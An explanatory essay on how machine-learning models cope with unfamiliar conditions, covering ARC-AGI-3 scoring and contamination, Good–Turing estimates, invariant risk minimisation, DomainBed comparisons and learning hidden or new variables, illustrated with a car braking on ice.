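Interactive games separate the problem of working out unfamiliar rules from that of seeing. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games that François Chollet, the critic of frozen models, helped to design. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. *VISTA* (2026), which connects language models to these games through pictures, lists what the player has to infer, including the roles of objects, the effects of actions and any hidden states. Like grip, a hidden state changes what an action does without being visible.

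The designers avoided letters, numbers, cultural symbols and resemblances to existing games. To test for novelty, they checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them had completed.

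If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a* actions, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight in the total, and an unfinished level scores zero.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March 2026 release, scored 0.50% according to the paper's April revision. A system that finishes only the first level of a five-level game, and does so as efficiently as a person, scores 6.7% for that game. If it did that in about one game out of 13 and finished nothing else, its overall score would be 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes a model its observations and manages what it keeps in memory.

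*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes language-model agents as rapidly closing the gap with people on interactive tests. Their progress is good evidence for the part of the view about combining familiar features. Each game in the tests had new rules, but the designers built them all from a few things that people grasp early in life, such as objects that persist, simple geometry, gravity and agents that pursue goals. A system with features for those things can use them to describe an unfamiliar game.

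However, broad training alone was apparently not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the first real progress on the older ARC puzzles to models that reason at length before answering, and reports that models without this step still did poorly in March 2026. In the games, a system can also act and observe what happens, so it collects new evidence instead of relying entirely on old data. Pearl and Chollet both complained that models trained on past data lack this ability.

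The novelty may also be smaller than it appears. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an older version of the puzzles, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. To guard against the same problem, it keeps 110 of the new games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones. Developers can still generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and a higher score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that.

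Results on the public games are much weaker evidence. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* notes that well-designed harnesses now reach the top of the scale on them, but the foundation released its own harness, which scores 100% by replaying human solutions. A harness can also help on one game and not another. With a harness from Duke, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0.0% on another.

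The foundation concluded from the 97.1% that reading the grid did not hold models back. It had intended the difficulty to lie in "reasoning, rather than perception". The grid gives the player every cell exactly, without glare, blur or fog, so the games don't test whether a model would compute the right features from an unfamiliar camera picture. The games also pause until the player moves, whereas a car sliding on ice at 20 m/s keeps moving while its software works out why it isn't slowing down. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* also calls for tests that challenge familiar assumptions, which might include a game where objects don't persist.

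### Estimating how much is still unseen

A simple rule from statistics gives a rough idea of how much novelty remains. Suppose that a company has sorted 10,000 unusual road scenes into kinds, and that 300 of those kinds occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next unusual scene will be of an unseen kind as

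N₁/N = 300/10,000 = 3%

where N is the number of scenes and N₁ is the number of kinds that occurred once. To see why, take one scene out of the records and pretend that it is the next one to arrive. It will be of an unseen kind only if no other scene of its kind is left in the records, and this is true of exactly 300 of the 10,000 scenes.

The estimate assumes that the next scene comes from the same source as the recorded ones. If the company moves to another city, or a new kind of electric scooter goes on sale, 3% may be far too low. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its scenes. If each combination counts as a separate kind, the pedestrian with the disco ball adds one to N₁, but if objects and activities are counted separately, nothing in the scene is rare in a broad enough collection. Supporters of broad training are in effect assuming that the second way of counting matters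 more.

Neither count includes variables that nobody recorded. If the firm sorted its stops by speed alone, a stop on ice from 20 m/s would look like the most common kind in the records. The rule could then give an estimate close to zero for a car about to drive on ice for the first time.

More data will lower the 3%, but how quickly depends on the mixture of common and rare kinds. Suppose first that there are about 2,850 kinds, all equally common. After 10,000 scenes, about 3% of new scenes are of an unseen kind, and after 20,000 only 0.09% are. Now suppose that a few kinds are common and infinitely many are rare, with the frequency of the kth most common kind proportional to 1/k^1.6. After 10,000 scenes, about 3% of new scenes are again of an unseen kind, but after 20,000 a little over 2% still are, and after a million about 0.5% are. At that point, a company whose vehicles met 10,000 unusual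 scenes a day would still encounter about 50 of an unseen kind daily.

Statisticians call the second mixture heavy-tailed. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that surprises on the road may also have a heavy tail. If so, developers can't make a car safe just by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Many robotaxi recalls follow this pattern.

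Suppose that a fleet meets a dangerous surprise every 2,000 miles on average, and that all kinds of surprise are equally common. If there are 50 kinds, the fleet will probably meet all of them within a million miles, about ten times each, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 50,000 kinds, the same million miles produce 500 surprises, almost all different. Fixing all of those removes about 1% of the danger, so the fleet then meets a surprise about every 2,020 miles instead of every 2,000.

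Rare events can also be the most harmful. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares them to lottery prizes. A sample of tickets will include some small prizes but probably not the grand prize, so a model trained on that sample would probably have no example of the largest payout. A severe crash is similarly rare and extreme, but it is a loss instead of a win. The Good–Turing estimate counts a harmless disco ball and a fatal collision equally, so even a small share of unseen scenes could account for much of the remaining harm.

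The calculation with 50,000 kinds assumes that each kind needs its own fix, and broad training may change that. A model that recognises things people carry can deal with a disco ball, a mirror and a cello without a separate fix for each. Koopman agrees that it helps to generalise from observed road data to whole classes of unusual situations, but he thinks cars must also cope with situations nobody foresaw. How far broad training can shorten the tail depends on what the tail contains. For a fleet that has only driven in a warm city, the disco ball is a new combination of familiar things. The first frost is harder, because the fleet's own records don't connect the look of a frosty road to its cars' stopping distance, even if the model's general training covered ice thoroughly.

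## The view that a model should rely on features that stay valid

A car that computes its stopping distance as v²/(2a), from its speed v and deceleration a, doesn't need a new feature the first time it drives on frost, because the formula still holds. Researchers who study invariance want models to find features like deceleration on their own, by checking which relations stayed the same through the changes in past data.

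A single pool of data can't show which relations are stable, but two sets collected under different conditions can. In a rainy town, drivers run their wipers almost only on wet roads, so running wipers are a good sign of a long stopping distance. In a dusty town, drivers also use them to clean the windscreen, so the sign is weaker. Deceleration predicts the distance equally well in both towns. If the firm mixes the two sets of records, it can no longer see this difference. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers routinely mix their data. MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would be alike. The paper proposes keeping data from different conditions apart and calls each set an environment.

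Statisticians had already used environments to look for causes. Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, tests subsets of the measured variables to find one whose relation to the variable being predicted is the same in every environment. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, and in a photograph the measured variables are pixels, and no single pixel represents a cow. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was an attempt to learn the stable features from the raw input.

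### Invariant risk minimisation

As before, Φ computes the features and w turns them into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

under one constraint: in every environment, no other w would do better with the same features. Without the constraint, this would be ERM. The constraint excludes features that need different predictors in different places. The best way to use the wipers differs between the rainy town and the dusty one, so Φ has to drop them.

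Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on a task called Colored MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so even a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pictures in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but in only 10% of the test pictures.

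Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training, so a model trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) relies on it more than on shape. The constraint in invariant risk minimisation (IRM) rules out colour because its relationship to the label differs between the training environments. For a red digit, the best estimate of the chance that the label is 1 is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, and a single predictor can't output both. For a digit from 5 to 9, the best estimate is 75% in both, so the constraint allows the model to use shape.

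Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version uses a penalty instead, and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ makes the whole prediction, as a score that is positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. The number w multiplies that score and is fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, the score is not the best one for that environment, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

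Suppose a model uses only colour, with the score for 85% certainty, ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. With the usual logistic loss, the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087 in the first environment, where 85% is too high, and −0.087 in the second, where it is too low. The squares of these derivatives sum to 0.015. A model that uses only the digit's shape has the score ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, and both its derivatives are zero. Its loss, summed over the environments, is higher (1.125 against 0.845), so it beats this colour model only if λ is above about 19.

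| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Perfect digit recognition (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by about 50 points, even though the researchers didn't specify that colour was the problem. ERM on grey pictures did even better, but only because the researchers knew to remove colour. The task didn't require a new variable, since the shape of the digit was visible in every training picture.

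### When invariance picks the wrong features

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, where colour is the only misleading feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a more general case, in which some features keep the same relation to the label while the relation for d others changes between environments. If everything is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its best solution relies partly on the changing features and has a lower training error than the right predictor. Photographs may have hundreds of changing features, but few photo collections cover that many environments.

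IRM can accept features whose reliability changes between environments, because the changes can cancel out. Suppose that wipers and headlights are both signs of a wet road, but wipers are the stronger sign in one town and headlights in another. Neither satisfies the constraint alone, but their sum may be an equally good sign in both towns, in which case IRM accepts it. The sum would be misleading in a third town where the law requires headlights all day, because headlights there would not indicate a wet road.

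For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a deceptive solution exists. It uses the stable features for nearly all inputs that resemble the training data, so its penalty is close to zero, but it behaves like ERM almost everywhere else. If the misleading correlations reverse, it does worse than chance. The only sure protection is training environments that cover nearly all the possible ones, in which case ERM could be expected to do equally well. The proof doesn't show that training would reach this solution, and on Colored MNIST it evidently didn't.

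### Changing the weights, the pictures or the deployed model

Group distributionally robust optimisation changes how much each error counts. ERM lowers the average loss, so a rare group of examples has little influence. The group method lowers the loss of the group with the highest loss, in practice by giving more weight to groups with larger errors. If the firm's records include a few frosty stops with the wipers off, those stops can have little effect under ERM, but the group method gives their large errors more weight, so the model has to start using the grip reading.

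The method needs labelled groups, including one where the shortcut fails. Colored MNIST has no such group in training, because colour predicts the label better than shape even in the environment where colour is less reliable (80% against 75%). Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, this kind of robust optimisation amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and any weighted average of colour's 80% and 90% accuracies is higher than shape's 75%. Reweighting also can't replace a missing input. If speed is the only input and 90% of the stops from 20 m/s are on dry road, ERM predicts a stopping distance of 47 m. The group method predicts 117 m, which cuts the worst error from 157 m to 87 m but is still wrong on both surfaces.

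Data augmentation adds cropped, mirrored, recoloured or grey copies of the training examples and keeps the original labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as "feature removal", because a feature that the alteration scrambles no longer helps to predict the label. Random recolouring would solve Colored MNIST, but mirroring street scenes would remove the difference between left and right, which a self-driving car needs when it moves from the US to the UK. Developers therefore have to know which features are safe to remove.

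Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, based on inputs that have no answers attached. One common form updates the averages and spreads that a network uses to rescale its features. Suppose that a feature averaged 10 with a spread of 2 in daytime training pictures, and averages 5 with a spread of 1 at night. With the old numbers, a value of 6 at night becomes (6 − 10)/2 = −2. With the new ones it becomes (6 − 5)/1 = 1, the same as a value of 12 by day. If the average fell because the streets were emptier, the update makes the model worse by removing a real difference. The update also doesn't help the dry-road model on ice, because the speeds it receives as inputs haven't changed.

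### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a set of tests called DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ERM, under equal conditions. It has seven collections of pictures, each divided into domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each network on all but one of a collection's domains and tested it on the remaining one. Across 45,900 training runs, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and group robust optimisation 65.5%. The best method, which aligns the averages and correlations of features across domains, reached 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings.

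The researchers suspect that ERM did so well because they gave it a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, which earlier comparisons had not combined. How they chose settings such as λ also mattered. On Colored MNIST, averaged over tests on each of the three environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when they chose settings using held-out pictures from the training domains. When they used pictures from the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Models that use colour do well on held-out training pictures, so choosing settings with those pictures favours ones that make IRM behave like ERM. A developer facing a truly new environment has only training pictures to choose with.

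The averages in this comparison are weaker evidence against the idea of invariance than they seem, because the other six collections mostly test covariate shift, while IRM is designed for correlations that change. But those six collections are much closer to the data a developer is likely to meet than red and green digits are.

Recent comparisons have mostly given similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested methods that infer people's activities from phone sensors. No alternative training objective significantly beat ERM in either of two settings, and several did significantly worse in one of them. The strongest method, a refined form of ordinary training called ERM++, scored 0.8 points higher than ERM in that setting, but the difference may have been due to chance.

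Published gains can also shrink when others repeat the experiment. IB-ERM, a 2021 method that limits how much information the features carry, had a reported score of 56.4% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun in which it scored 50.3%, against 49.0% for ERM. On pictures of office and household objects, ERM scored higher, with 67.1% against 65.6%. The paper proposes a competing method, so its reruns may not show IB-ERM at its best.

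### The useful feature is often already there

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson offered one reason why ordinary training is hard to beat. They took ERM-trained networks that relied on misleading cues, such as the water behind a water bird. They kept Φ fixed and retrained only the last layer, w, on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the kind of bird. This often matched or beat methods designed to reduce reliance on such cues. Retraining w can't add a feature, so Φ must already have computed something useful about the bird itself, and the original w had given the background too much weight.

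The result depends on the pictures used for retraining. When OpenAI fitted a new last layer for CLIP to ImageNet's photographs, performance on other collections did not improve on average. Someone has to supply examples in which the shortcut fails, so they must know or suspect what the shortcut is.

Better features can raise accuracy far more than a better objective. In DomainBed, ordinary training (ERM) with a standard ImageNet network averaged 85.7% on PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training of a linear classifier on CLIP features reached 95.0% with the smallest CLIP model and 98.6% with the largest. The paper's own method, which also gives the classifier a description of the picture's style, such as "a pencil sketch", scored the same 98.6% with the largest model. As with ImageNet-R, though, the drawings were probably not new to CLIP.

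The firm that logs only speed has no hidden feature to recover. If it retrains the last layer on stops on icy roads, the model will predict icy-road stopping distances for every road.

### Coping with enough changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that relying on stable features doesn't let a system avoid learning how the world works if it has to cope with enough different changes. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a reward. The agent's regret is the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant, and any random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

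If the agent decides optimally after every such change, an observer can use its decisions alone to work out the causal relationships among all the variables that influence the payoff, along with their probabilities. This holds in all but a few finely tuned cases. If the agent has a small regret, the observer can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

An example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A driver can cross a bridge, which is worth 1 if the surface is dry and −4 if it is icy, or take a detour worth 0. The best policy is to cross whenever the chance of ice is below 20%. An observer wants to know r, the chance of ice when the temperature is −5 °C. The observer tells the driver that the bridge will be iced artificially with probability q and otherwise cooled to −5 °C, so the total chance of ice is q + (1 − q)r. If the driver switches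 to the detour when q rises past 1/9, then 1/9 + (8/9)r = 0.2, and r is 10%. The driver needs to know r to choose correctly for every q, so the observer can work it out from those choices without being told.

The theorem takes the set of variables as given and fixed. The agent doesn't have to observe them all, so friction can belong to the set even if the car has no grip sensor. But Richens and Everitt note that interventions don't naturally represent a shift that changes the set itself. They also prove only that a successful agent must have learned a causal model. They add that an agent can't learn one if the training data don't identify it, which is the dry-road firm's position. By the theorem, no choice of features will let the firm's model cope with every change in grip.

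The 2024 proof covers decisions that don't alter the environment, such as predictions, so it doesn't apply to a car whose braking changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to extend it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, removes this restriction.

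### Environments with no inputs in common

Suppose the firm now records deceleration, a, in two towns, and every stop is from 20 m/s. In the dry town, a is always 6.9 m/s² and the car stops in 29 m. In the wet town, a is always 3.9 m/s² and the car needs 51 m. IRM requires one predictor that is optimal in both towns. But the data from each town determine the best prediction only at that town's value of a, and the two values differ.

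The curve d = 200/a, the true law at this speed, passes through both points, and so does a straight line. Both have zero error in each town, so both satisfy IRM's constraint. On ice, where a is about 0.98 m/s², the curve gives 204 m and the line gives 73 m.

Arjovsky discusses two possible solutions in his thesis. The first is to push the model towards features whose values overlap across environments, but too much pressure may erase differences that matter. Here, the difference between the towns determines the stopping distance. The second is to assume a simple structure, such as a predictor that is linear in the features, so that data from one region also constrain predictions elsewhere. This helps only if the features suit the assumption. A predictor linear in 1/a gives 204 m on ice, and one linear in a gives 73 m. Both fit the two towns' records equally well, so the reason for choosing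 1/a has to come from physics or from a stop on a third surface.

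## The view that new variables can be learned by methods built to find them

A stop on a third surface would give the firm new data, and a fourth group of researchers wants software that can turn such data into new variables. They accept that a quantity has to vary before anyone can learn its effect. But they object that ordinary training is designed only to lower the error, not to work out how many separate quantities underlie the data or what they are.

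In an announcement from Columbia Engineering (2022), the roboticist Hod Lipson argues that a science needs variables before it can have laws. People had always known that some things move faster than others, but Newton could write F = ma only after velocity and acceleration had been defined as quantities. Lipson had earlier worked on Eureqa, a program that finds laws in experimental data but needs a person to tell it which variables to use. His group then tried to find the variables automatically too.

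### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from videos of moving things. One was a double pendulum, a rod that hangs from the end of another rod. A physicist describes its state with four numbers, the angle and the angular velocity of each rod. A single video frame of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast or in which direction the rods are moving.

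The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the next two frames from two consecutive ones. The network had a bottleneck, a middle layer with far fewer numbers than the pictures. If the predictions are accurate, the bottleneck must contain enough information about the motion to predict the next frames. But it held 64 numbers in one version and 8,192 in another, still far too many to serve as a list of variables.

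Chen and colleagues tried shrinking the bottleneck until the predictions failed, but they failed before the bottleneck was small enough. They instead studied the geometry of the numbers in the large bottleneck. Each pair of frames gives one point in a space with 64 or 8,192 dimensions, and the points fill only a small part of that space. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the search distance from any point doubles the number of neighbours within it. If they lie on a surface, the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it is multiplied by 2ᵈ. For example, if the number rises from 10 to 260 when the distance doubles, then 2ᵈ = 26 and d is about 4.7.

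The researchers used an algorithm by Levina and Bickel that estimates the number of dimensions, d, from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. Let Tⱼ be the distance to the jth nearest neighbour. The average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over all the neighbours closer than the kth is about 1/d, so the reciprocal of that average gives an estimate of d. The researchers then trained a second network to compress the bottleneck to that many numbers and reconstruct it from them. They call these numbers neural state variables.

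Chen, Huang and colleagues, in the *Appendix* to their paper, compare the estimates with the true counts for six systems.

| System | True number of variables | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Circle moving round a circular path | 2 | 2.19 |
| Spiral wave in a simulated chemical reaction | 2 | 2.16 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick (two linked sticks on a stand) | 4 | 4.89 |
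| Double pendulum with a spring as its upper arm | 6 | 5.34 |

The last three estimates all round to 5, which is wrong each time. The researchers instead rounded to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the right answer for all six, but the reasoning comes from physics, so the method isn't quite as free of prior knowledge as the paper claims. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since two of the four alternatives they tried put the circle's count above 5.

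The program also returned 8 variables for an "air dancer" (a fabric figure that a fan blows about), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a video of a fire. Nobody knows the correct numbers for these systems, so the main reason to take the program's results seriously is that it did well on pendulums.

The method counts only what varied in the recordings. In the circle videos, speed was constant within each video but differed between videos, so it counts as one of the two variables. The radius of the path was the same in all 1,100 videos, so it doesn't count. Likewise, the single pendulum was 0.5 m long in every video. A 1 m pendulum would swing at 3.8 radians per second instead of 5.4, but compressing those videos can't reveal a variable for length. The firm's records have the same gap because they all come from dry roads.

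### What the four numbers contain

To find out what the double pendulum's four variables meant, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the rods' angles and velocities from them. Its average error was about 10° for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the velocities. When they used four numbers extracted from the 64-number bottleneck by a standard linear method instead, the errors rose to about 17° for the angles, and 197 and 322 degrees per second for the velocities. So the four variables contained much of the information a physicist would want, but mixed together. According to Columbia Engineering, two of them loosely matched the angles of the rods. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match.

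The variables were still useful for prediction. To predict further ahead, the researchers fed each predicted pair of frames back into the network. With a large bottleneck, the double pendulum soon blurred or disappeared into the background, but with four variables it stayed recognisable. Almost any combination of values for the four variables corresponds to a pendulum in some position. Most combinations of 8,192 numbers don't correspond to any position, so small errors in them can produce a prediction that isn't a possible picture of the pendulum.

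The same effect helped with unfamiliar pictures. The researchers covered part of the first frames with a coloured square, altered the background or added random noise. Predictions from the large bottleneck could fail after a single step, while those from the four variables stayed reasonable. Because the pictures changed and the mechanics didn't, this is good evidence that a short list of variables helps a model cope with covariate shift, but no evidence that the model would cope with a heavier rod or a stiffer hinge.

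Compressing to four variables also made single-step predictions less accurate than those from the large bottleneck. As a compromise, the researchers took three to six steps with the large bottleneck and then one with the four variables, which brought the prediction back to a physically possible pendulum.

### Making the variables smoother

Even when the pendulum moved smoothly, the numbers that described it could jump from one frame to the next. This makes them awkward for a scientist, who would like to calculate how fast a variable is changing. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a penalty for large jumps. If V(t) is the list of variables at time t and Δt is the time between frames, the main part of the penalty is

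max(0, ‖V(t+2Δt) − V(t)‖ − 2L₀)

so a movement of up to 2L₀ over two frames costs nothing and a longer one costs more. The easiest way to avoid this penalty would be to give every frame the same values, which would remove all the jumps and all the information. A second penalty prevents this by pushing the values to spread out evenly over the available space.

Huang and colleagues also re-estimated the dimension from the same double pendulum videos. They averaged the results from bottlenecks of 64 and 8,192 numbers and got 4.39, which rounds to the correct whole number, 4. For air or water flowing past a cylinder, they got 2.52 and rounded it to 3, which agrees with earlier mathematical work on such flows. The earlier rule of rounding to an even number would have given 2.

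With smooth variables, the researchers could train another network, F, to give the variables' rate of change at every point, so that dV/dt = F(V). A state of rest is a point where F(V) = 0. They solved this equation for the single pendulum and converted the solution back into a picture, which showed the pendulum hanging straight down. Such a state need not appear in any training video. By measuring how F changes near a state of rest, they also estimated how fast each system oscillates after a slight nudge. For the single pendulum they got 5.16 radians per second, against a true value of 5.43. For a weight on a spring, a simpler system, they got 10.6 against 8.94, an error of 19%.

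The researchers then produced videos of pendulums that slow down and come to rest, although the single pendulum's training videos had no friction. They added the slowing themselves, as an extra term, −γ(V − V_rest), which pulls every variable towards its resting value, so the model had not generalised to a new variable. Friction in a real pendulum instead acts on the velocity, and its strength has to be measured. The experiment does show that smooth variables make it convenient for people to add something the data lacked.

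Huang and colleagues say that their conclusions about long-term behaviour are suggestive and need mathematical checking. Their method also assumes that the system changes continuously, and they leave collisions and other sudden changes to future work. This assumption would exclude the moment when a car hits a lorry, but not the slide before it.

### How a hidden variable shows in a model's errors

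The double pendulum's variables were hidden among pixels, but the camera recorded their effects. A firm that logs only speed and braking distance has no images of the road to compress. If grip varies from stop to stop, the only trace of it is in the errors left after the firm fits the best possible model.

Suppose grip varies between 0.6 and 0.8 but is not recorded. Braking distances from 10 m/s then range from 6.4 m to 8.5 m, a spread of 2.1 m. From 20 m/s they range from 25.5 m to 34.0 m, a spread of 8.5 m. The model predicts a distance near the middle of each range, and its average error is about zero at both speeds. The average error is therefore no sign that anything is missing, but the spread is, because it quadruples when the speed doubles.

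This pattern rules out some explanations. Careless use of a tape measure would produce about the same spread at both speeds. A varying delay before the brakes begin to work would make the spread double when the speed doubles, since the car travels twice as far during the same delay. A spread that grows with v² suggests that something is changing the braking force. That could be grip, but worn brakes or a sloping road would have the same effect. The firm can therefore infer from the errors that a variable is missing and roughly how it acts, but can't identify the variable.

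### Out-of-variable generalisation

Someone else may have measured the missing quantity. In *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) consider two medical laboratories. The first records patients' lifestyles, blood tests and diseases. The second records blood tests and genetic data, but not diseases. They ask whether the second laboratory can use the first one's records to predict disease from blood tests and genetic data, even though nobody has measured genes and disease in the same patients.

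In their notation, the outcome is Y = φ(X₁, X₂, X₃) + ε, where ε is random noise. The first laboratory records X₁, X₂ and Y, and the second records X₂ and X₃. The two laboratories' predictions should agree for any given blood test, once each averages over the variable the other lacks. Guo and colleagues proved that this requirement isn't enough, because infinitely many predictors satisfy it and some are arbitrarily far from the right one.

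Extra information comes from the first laboratory's errors. Let m be the average of X₃, and let s be the slope of φ with respect to X₃, that is, how much the outcome changes when X₃ rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. If the effect of X₃ is roughly a straight line, the error of the best model is

r = s(X₃ − m) + ε

Squaring the errors and averaging them gives s² times the variance of X₃, plus the variance of the noise. The laboratory doesn't know how noisy its data are, so it can't separate the two parts, and squaring also hides whether s is positive or negative. Guo and colleagues therefore use the average of the cubed errors:

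E[r³] = s³ E[(X₃ − m)³] + E[ε³]

E stands for an average. The other terms in the expansion are zero because X₃ − m and ε are independent and both average zero. If the noise is normally distributed, it is symmetric about zero, so E[ε³] is zero too. The second laboratory can calculate E[(X₃ − m)³] from its measurements of X₃. Dividing the other average by this one and taking the cube root gives s, with the correct sign.

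The method also works on braking distances. Suppose the firm's cars brake from 20 m/s, with a grip of 0.8 in 80% of stops and 0.7 in the other 20%, and the firm doesn't record the grip. The stops take 25.5 m or 29.1 m, and the model predicts the average, 26.2 m. Its errors are −0.73 m in 80% of cases and +2.91 m in 20%, so the cubed errors average about 4.63. A road authority has measured grip on the same roads without recording any stops. Its values differ from their average of 0.78 by +0.02 or −0.08, and the cubes of those differences average −0.000096. Dividing 4.63 by −0.000096 and taking the cube root gives −36.4, so each extra 0.01 of grip shortens the stop by about 36 cm. The firm can now predict 27.3 m for a grip of 0.75, where the true distance is 27.2 m.

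On ice, where the grip is 0.1, the same calculation gives 51 m instead of the true 204 m. The slope describes the effect of grip near the values in the data, and the true curve is much steeper at low grip. Recording 1/μ instead of μ would avoid the problem, much as choosing 1/a did for the firm's two towns.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with five random functions of each kind. The table shows the average squared error for smooth functions of three causes. The model on the left was trained on plenty of examples with all the relevant variables, and the model on the right ignores the new variable.

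| Effect of the new variable | Trained on all relevant variables | Cubed-error method | Ignores the new variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, same slope everywhere | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Straight line, slope depends on the other causes | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Curved | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.46 |

The method nearly matches the ideal when the effect is linear, as the theory predicts, and still helps when the effect is curved. The results are rough because each row covers only five functions, and the 0.67, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.59. In a separate test, a model trained directly on cases that recorded both the new variable and the outcome needed about 100 of them to match the method. Avoiding the need to collect those cases is a real advantage if the outcome is a rare disease, but a firm could probably carry out 100 test stops in a few days.

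The assumptions are demanding. The causes must be independent of one another, but speed and grip are not, because drivers slow down on slippery roads. The new variable must also have a lopsided distribution. If it varied symmetrically about its average, E[(X₃ − m)³], which the method divides by, would be zero. The simulations drew the causes from a gamma distribution, which is lopsided.

A more basic limitation is that the method works out the effect of X₃ only after people have named and measured it. If the road authority had measured the road's gradient instead of its grip, the calculation would have attributed the same errors to gradient and given a confident wrong answer. Guo and colleagues say they are far from a robust method for practical problems.

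### Why hidden causes are hard to pin down

Columbia Engineering reports that each time the researchers restarted their program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. Lipson took this as a hint that there are other ways to do physics, and that some phenomena may look complicated only because people describe them with the wrong variables. The result would also be expected if the videos don't determine the variables. Angle and angular velocity describe a pendulum, but so do many combinations of the two, and nothing in the training favored one choice over another.

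This matters to someone who wants to change a variable. A car maker can change the grip of a tyre, but nobody can change "grip plus half the brightness of the sky" except by changing one or the other. Causal representation learning is the search for features that match the separate causes behind raw data, such as pictures, and for how those causes affect one another.

A small calculation shows why ordinary data are generally not enough. Suppose that two hidden causes, the wetness of the road z₁ and the brightness of the sky z₂, produce a set of pictures. They vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define two mixtures,

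s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The two mixtures are also independent, with the same averages and variances as wetness and brightness. For any model that generates pictures from wetness and brightness, another model generates exactly the same pictures, equally often, from the two mixtures. A learner therefore cannot tell which model is right from any number of pictures.

An intervention can distinguish wetness (z₁) and brightness (z₂) from the two mixtures of them. If someone hoses down the road and changes nothing else, z₁ changes and z₂ doesn't, but both mixtures change. A learner that is allowed to assume each intervention affects a single cause therefore has a reason to prefer wetness and brightness to the mixtures.

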